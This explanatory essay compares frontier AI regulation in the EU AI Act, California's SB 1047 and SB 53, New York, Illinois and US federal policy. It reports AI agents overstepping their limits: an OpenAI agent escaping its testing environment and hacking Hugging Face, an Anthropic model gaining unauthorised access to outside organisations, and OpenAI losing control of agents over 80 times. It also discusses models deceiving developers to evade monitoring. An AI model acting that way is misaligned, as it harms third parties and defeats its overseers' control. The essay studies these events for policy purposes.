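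The safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or the harm they could do to health, security, fundamental rights or society. Officials would find this hard to measure for every new model, so the law starts with the amount of computation used in training. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having systemic risk unless its provider can show otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. That threshold is a tenth of the general one in Biden's 2023 order. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training on that scale cost tens of millions of euros.

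The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It says it can consider how the model performs in evaluations, how many people use it and what tools it can operate.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. Companies budget their computing power before a large training run, so they may have to give notice before the model exists. When it gives notice, the provider can argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission disagrees, the safety duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission may also designate a model that it discovers without being notified, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

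The provider then has four duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces. It must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. It must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use. It must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

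The Act departs more clearly from the minimal state role than Biden's order did, because it obliges companies to reduce the risks they find, rather than just report what they are doing. But a provider can notify the Commission, complete its own assessment and release the model without waiting for approval, so Magma would still make the central decision in Karnofsky's scenario.

### What the AI Office can demand

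The AI Office would usually begin with an informal dialogue. If that is not enough, the Commission can request documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must give its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

If the documents leave the matter unclear, or the Act's scientific panel issues an alert, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that officials can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses the Office risks a fine, whereas the British institute relies on providers to grant such access voluntarily.

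The third power is to intervene. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists what the Commission may request:

- steps to comply with the general duties on documentation, copyright and representation;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level;
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

Oddly, the article applies the condition about a prior evaluation only to the middle item. As worded, a recall, the most drastic measure, need only be "necessary and appropriate". Lawyers will probably argue about this if the Commission ever attempts one.

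A company that ignores a request made under the article can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The 3 percent limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and hear its side. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

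These powers are closer to IAIA's than any the safety institutes have. Their weakness is that they work through the market. A developer that withdraws a model from Europe can still sell it elsewhere and use it to build a successor. A recall of an open-weight model would also come too late for copies people had already downloaded.

### What a signatory of the Code of Practice writes down

The Act gives little detail on how to evaluate a model or how much risk is acceptable. The Commission appointed independent experts to supply it, and published their General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models, while the third and last, on safety and security, covers only those with systemic risk.

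*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company that signs its safety chapter to start by writing a safety framework. In it, the company defines tiers of risk, justifies the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable, and describes the protections each tier calls for. It also estimates, with reasons, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. If Magma had signed the Code, its leaders would have had to give EU regulators a written account of much of their belief that transformative AI was close.

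The company must also state in the framework whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to develop, release or use a model. It has to confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days. After release, the company reviews the framework at least once a year, and sooner if an accident or near miss suggests it is inadequate.

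The company runs lighter tests throughout development, at trigger points it has chosen in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute. Before release it must carry out a full assessment, in which it identifies and analyses the risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and repeats the assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the risks that providers must address include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Cotra's story, published less than four years earlier, was about loss of control.

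The company must record the results in a Model Report for the AI Office before it puts the model on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* summarises this and the remaining commitments. Signatories must secure their models against theft, unless a more capable model is already free to download. This exception is sensible because thieves would gain little. Signatories must also assign responsibility for risk within the company, report serious incidents, and publish summaries of their framework and reports where necessary.

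Much of this resembles what sixteen companies promised at Seoul. The order of events matches Karnofsky's December 2022 sketch, in which companies try out standards and governments then adopt them. Now, however, a regulator holds the documents and can ask why the company departed from them. The company still sets its own tiers and decides where its model falls, subject to challenge by the AI Office.

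### Who signed, and who refused

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The company said it supported AI safety, as The Standard reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, but it objected to other parts of the Code, especially the copyright rules.

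Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking "the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, also said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer appears on the list of signatories.

Although Meta refused to sign the Code, it still has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties under the Act, while for signatories the Commission mainly checks whether they are following the Code, as it explained when it invited companies to sign. The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so signing is not a full defence.

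### The timetable and the Digital Omnibus

The duties for general-purpose models began a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year, the AI Office promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented all their commitments. Models already on sale when the duties began were given two more years to comply, until August 2027. These include OpenAI's o3, which few people are likely to be using by then.

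In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The package became Regulation 2026/1744, which the EU published on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates for high-risk AI.

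| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Same |
| The Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Same |
| Duties for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Same |
| High-risk uses, such as employment and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

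The Omnibus delayed the older part of the law, which covers uses of AI, but did not change the newer part, which covers models. The Commission's official text of 27 July 2026 marks every passage that the Omnibus changed, and none of them are in the articles on the compute threshold, notification, information requests, withdrawal or fines.

The Omnibus enlarged the AI Office's job by giving it sole charge of AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). That would cover a chatbot or agent that OpenAI builds on its own model. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

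### The first months of enforcement

The European Commission gained its formal powers on 2 August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the law. It had played down the change beforehand, saying it would continue the "technical compliance dialogues" that the AI Office had been holding with providers for a year and would use its formal powers only where those dialogues were not enough.

In accidents over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. By 31 July the European Commission was in talks with both companies, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

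On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) described the requests as a preliminary step that might lead to formal investigations. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI models, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that he had found the Office "very cooperative" until then. He took the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to have their documents and legal representatives in place. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties.

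The Commission sharpened its language in September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, disclosed that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor their models. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

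As far as is publicly known, the Office had done no more than ask questions to enforce the rules on these models by early December. That is modest enforcement for four months, though a court would probably have overturned a quick fine.

### Objections to the model rules

European companies complained about the burden from the start. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to delay both the high-risk rules and the model rules by two years. They later got most of the delay they wanted on the high-risk rules but none on the model rules. Refusing to delay the model rules is easier to defend, because few companies bear their full burden. A company that adapts someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and smaller companies may submit less detailed reports.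 The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would bind only 5 to 15 providers. Mistral signed the Code even though it had asked for the delay.

That assumption depends on a threshold that is becoming outdated. In a July 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the drafters warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP within a few years. Many of them would be well behind the frontier, and their makers would face duties meant for OpenAI and Google. Better training methods also allow a model to become dangerous with less compute, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold.

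The Act addresses both problems. The Commission must raise or otherwise amend the threshold when changes in technology require it, providers can contest the presumption, and officials can designate a smaller model. A year after the drafters' warning, the threshold was still 10^25. All three remedies require people who know what current models can do, and the AI Office has too few of them.

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff as enforcement began. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The drafters had called for 100 in the safety unit, about as many technical staff as the British institute says it has. They blamed the shortfall on slow recruitment and ordinary civil-service pay, and said that nobody at the Office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier.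 The Commission has since appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, as lead scientific adviser. Outside experts can help with an evaluation, but they are a poor substitute for staff who follow the same companies every week. The staff shortage is the most serious practical weakness, because the Office's right of access is of little use if it cannot test what it receives.

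The United States has pressed the EU to loosen its rules. Its diplomats objected to the draft Code in April 2025, and that August President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The model rules have survived so far, and the Commission said the high-risk rules were delayed because technical standards were not finished. But sending questionnaires to 30 companies on three continents provokes little opposition, so a heavy fine on an American developer would be a better test of the Commission's independence.

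### Whether the Act binds American developers

The AI Act's rules legally apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, including by selling online access or offering a download, wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before doing so. The Commission calculates fines on worldwide turnover, so a company cannot reduce its potential fine by keeping its European business small.

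In practice, the Act binds companies that want European customers. A developer can stay away, as Meta partly did in July 2024, when it withheld a new model from the EU and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. California's SB 53, by comparison, applies in the state where several leading developers have their headquarters. A company that does sell in Europe has to assess its model before release, and because it usually sells the same model in the United States, the Act's effects are hard to confine to Europe.

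The Act's reach is least certain before a model reaches the market, which is when the summer's accidents happened. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This favours the companies, but the duty to reduce systemic risk expressly includes risks from development. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

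## California's vetoed bill and the state laws that followed

The EU can regulate American developers only because they sell in Europe, but most of them are based in California. In August 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed a much milder law by the same state senator. New York and Illinois followed with laws of their own.

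### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and whose training took more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's executive order. It also covered fine-tuned versions of these models (versions trained further on new data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year from 2027, but it could not have lowered the cost thresholds.

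The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for "critical harms" and when it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. The public would have received a redacted copy, and the attorney general could have requested the full one.

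Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting with little supervision in a way that would be a crime for a person.

The bill's most important provision barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything except training and evaluation, if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The provision would therefore have applied to Magma as soon as it put Alex to work designing chips, even if it had no customers. Magma would have judged the risk itself and needed no permit, but the attorney general could have asked a court to overrule that judgment.

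From 2026, developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Cloud providers would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

The bill would have let the attorney general sue developers for breaching its duties, but it would not have made them liable for everything their models did. If a breach caused injury or damage, or put public safety in imminent danger, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for later breaches. A court could also have awarded damages. In deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care, the court could have compared the company's protocol with those of developers of similar models,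 so the more careful companies would have helped set the standard for the rest.

### Supporters and opponents

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as supporters, along with the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Elon Musk also supported the bill. Anthropic obtained amendments and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

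*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reported that OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened against the bill, which was unusual for state legislation. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, said after the veto that the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's position as the industry's global hub.

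Some critics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, worried that a shutdown duty covering downloaded copies might stop companies from releasing open-weight models. The final text addressed much of this concern by limiting the duty to copies the developer controlled. But developers would still have had to take reasonable care over what other people made from their models, so publishing the weights would have remained a legal risk.

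### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his message of 29 September 2024, Newsom (2024) objected to this particular bill but agreed with Wiener that California could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He also accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He had a point, since the $100 million threshold would have excluded a cheap but dangerous model however the agency set the compute threshold. That supports regulating some smaller models as well, but it is a poor reason to leave the largest ones unregulated. The law he signed a year later has the same weakness. It starts at the same 10^26 operations and reserves most of its duties for companies with more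 than $500 million in annual revenue.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. France, Germany and Italy had made a similar argument against the AI Act's model rules. That argument makes sense for software that screens job applicants, which is dangerous because of what employers do with it, but less sense for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because the developer can't know in advance which user will ask. It also fails when a model does damage before it has any users, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported Wiener's complaint that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

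Newsom had a stronger case when he asked for evidence. The British and American institutes had not yet published their first joint test of a model. There would have been little established practice to guide a company told to avoid "unreasonable risk", or a judge deciding whether it had done so. Still, the bill's audits, test records and incident reports would have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted first.

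### From the expert report to SB 53

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that leading researchers would help the state design a better one. Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court who has since joined Anthropic. In June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which summed up its approach as "trust but verify".

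Ziosi (2026) explains the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*. Early rules may stay in place even if they don't work, as Karnofsky feared, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The companies also have most of the technical knowledge. Ziosi therefore argues that the law should let them design their own precautions, make them publish the evidence, and give public bodies the means to check it.

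Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed this approach, but legislators weakened it before passing it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and made companies' assessments of their internal models confidential. Anthropic supported the bill and OpenAI opposed it. It passed the Assembly 57 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

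Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and his office blamed the federal government for failing to pass a "comprehensive, sensible AI policy" (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025)). Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls it the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

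The table compares the vetoed bill with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | Compute threshold kept, money test changed |
| Safety plan | Protocol written before training, detailed enough for outsiders to check | Published framework that the company must follow | Kept, with fewer requirements |
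| Unreasonable risk of critical harm | No release, and no use beyond training and evaluation | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Full shutdown | Company must be able to do it before training starts | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None; framework must describe the company's use of outside assessors | Dropped |
| Report on each new model | Statement of compliance to the attorney general within 30 days of first use or release | Public transparency report by the day of release | Replaced |
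| Internal use | Covered by the ban above | Confidential risk summaries to the state, normally every three months | Replaced |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including incidents that only raise the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, mostly after death, injury or catastrophe; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Narrowed |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents | Narrowed |
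| Maximum fine | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | Cut |
| Cloud providers | Must identify large customers | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Oversight | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models | No board; a state department recommends changes to definitions | Dropped |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned | Kept |

### What SB 53 makes companies do

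SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it will do if so, and how it protects unreleased model weights. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

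The company must then follow its framework, and the attorney general can fine it if it doesn't. This turns a voluntary promise like those made at Seoul into a legal duty, though the company chooses what to promise. The company can weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

When the company releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outsiders in them. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith.

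Incident reports go to the California Office of Emergency Services. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. No injury is required when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

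Companies may not punish employees in safety roles for telling the authorities or their managers about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who files a report. The San Francisco Public Press criticised the narrow definition of a whistleblower, which excludes thousands of junior staff, freelancers and board members. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law.

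The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that can be fined, while the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of turnover. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would probably worry more about bad publicity than about the fine. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information and report incidents, but the law provides no fine if they don't.

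### Frameworks and alleged breaches

Anthropic published a framework for the new law in December 2025. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

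The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, says OpenAI broke the law at least three times in 2026. Its first complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February. OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability "high". The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed the model could not do. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

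This dispute is hard to settle because the same company wrote the rule and interprets it. SB 1047 would have required wording that an outsider could check, but SB 53 does not. SB 53 also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a precise promise is easier to break.

The facts behind the later complaints are simpler. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and published no risk tiers for any of them. It published assessments under the Preparedness Framework, but that framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. But the Midas Project appears to have the stronger argument, because SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments made under the company's published framework, and the tiers are missing. As far as is publicly known, the attorney general had not brought a case under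 SB 53 over any of these releases by early December.

### The Hugging Face hack

The July attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days, was the first serious test of the incident rules. State officials concluded that it did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

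SB 1047 would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack within 72 hours. The bill covered incidents in which a model acted on its own, without a user's request, or the developer's controls critically failed, provided that the incident "demonstrably" raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that last condition, but that would have been awkward when the agents had just hacked another company. However, a reporting deadline starts when the company discovers the incident, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

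Wiener said Newsom should have signed the original bill. Newsom's spokeswoman told Mission Local that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats changed. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate containment or monitoring, and of misleading the public about its precautions. According to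 Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI had told investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which long predate SB 53 and are not specific to AI. The fines he seeks are only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but he also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Above all, he wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it operates. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

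If Attorney General Bonta wins, a general law will have given California more control over a frontier developer than its frontier AI law does. This kind of state action hardly figured in the 2022 plans. But it comes late, because Bonta could not sue until a hack had happened. He also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. Regular audits would have given the state a record to start from.

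### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The version it passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

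The reporting deadline is the same as SB 1047's and twelve days shorter than SB 53's. A shorter deadline helps only if the law's definition of an incident covers what happened, and the Hugging Face attack showed how easily a definition can leave out the events officials most need to hear about.

Illinois revived the vetoed bill's audit requirement. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audits begin in 2028, two years later than they would have under SB 1047. They should help with disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because an outside auditor will have to say whether OpenAI kept its promises. But an auditor can only compare a company's conduct with the standard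 that applies, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' laws as sharing requirements for transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company that operates nationwide will have to meet the strictest version of each, so Illinois's audit requirement could affect developers whose staff all work in San Francisco.

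### Vindication or delay

The veto can look like support for the minimal state role. Newsom governed the state with the most leading AI companies and said he took the danger seriously, but he still refused to let the state forbid a release. The companies kept writing their own standards, and SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the most alarming accident of 2026. California's actions would have required few changes to a 2022 plan in which Magma alone decided when a model was safe enough.

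California regulated leading AI companies ten months before the Hugging Face attack, contrary to the premise that governments would not do so before a crisis. The veto also caused less delay than it might seem, because SB 1047's audits and heaviest fines would have started in January 2026, the same month that SB 53 took effect. Other states then brought back the audits and the 72-hour deadline within two years of the veto.

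The second reading, that the veto delayed and narrowed regulation, therefore fits the events better, and the narrowing did more harm than the delay. California gave up the ban on dangerous releases, the provision most likely to affect Magma's central decision. Newsom wrote in 2024 that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but most of the reporting duties he signed in 2025 begin only after someone has been hurt, so the state also gave up early warning.

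SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a federal law could still eliminate the requirements that remain. Republicans in Washington had already tried once to block state AI laws by the time Newsom signed the bill.

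## The United States federal reversal of 2025 and the attempts to override state law

California wrote SB 53 while the federal government was moving in the opposite direction. In 2025 President Trump revoked the only federal requirement that frontier developers report on their models, his administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute and changed its mission, and he tried to stop the states from regulating AI. Congress refused to override state AI laws in 2025 and had still not done so by early December 2026.

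### The revocation of Order 14110

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked orders and memoranda. Trump's stated reasons for the whole list concerned diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation, not AI.

The duty to report large training runs, security measures and safety test results ended with the order. The Commerce Department had proposed in September 2024 to collect these reports every quarter, but it never finished the rule. Once the order was gone, no federal rule required a company like Magma to tell anyone that it was training a dangerous model.

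Trump signed a replacement, Order 14179, three days later. The order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It placed no duties on developers, but it gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. It also required them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind any actions that obstructed the new policy.

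The review could easily have ended the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up in response to Biden's order. The institute and its voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived. The revocation never threatened the export controls on chips, because they are based on export law.

### Vance at the Paris summit

Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy to other governments on 11 February 2025, at the Paris summit that followed Bletchley and Seoul. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He argued that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also argued that such regulation would protect the largest companies, because small ones cannot afford the lawyers, and gave the EU's privacy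 law as an example. He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, a line The Spectator put at the top of *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, while China signed it. A spokesman for the British prime minister said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Some supporters of more regulation were also critical. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the declaration because it was so vague, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity" (CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*).

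The declaration was not binding, so the United States avoided no obligations by refusing to sign it. American support for a joint diplomatic effort on AI safety ended in Paris, but technical cooperation with Britain continued, and the two countries' institutes were still testing models together in 2026.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

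CAISI's new mission left out safety as a general aim. It would study "demonstrable risks", such as hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. It would compare American AI systems with those of adversaries and look for hidden backdoors in foreign ones. It would also represent the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The body that tests American models therefore now also has the job of defending their makers against foreign regulators.

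Much of the old institute remained in CAISI, which stayed within NIST and could still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for national security risks. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under another name. But Carvao (2025) thought the new name marked a shift in priorities from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and international competition.

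MacKenzie was right about the daily work, since hacking and biology had also been the main subjects of the 2024 tests. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which an attacker could have combined to take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But Carvao's reading fits the mission better, and the word "demonstrable" could matter because nobody could demonstrate the deception in Cotra's story until it was too late. An institute with a general safety mandate has a reason to look for such deception, while CAISI would have to argue that doing so falls within its remit.

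### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, made the administration's case most fully. It argued that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards, and that private companies will win the race if government stays out of their way. It called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", whether state or federal. It also said that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". That complaint is fairer than Lutnick's because, although the order asked only for information, a government that collects safety reports may well go on to set safety rules.

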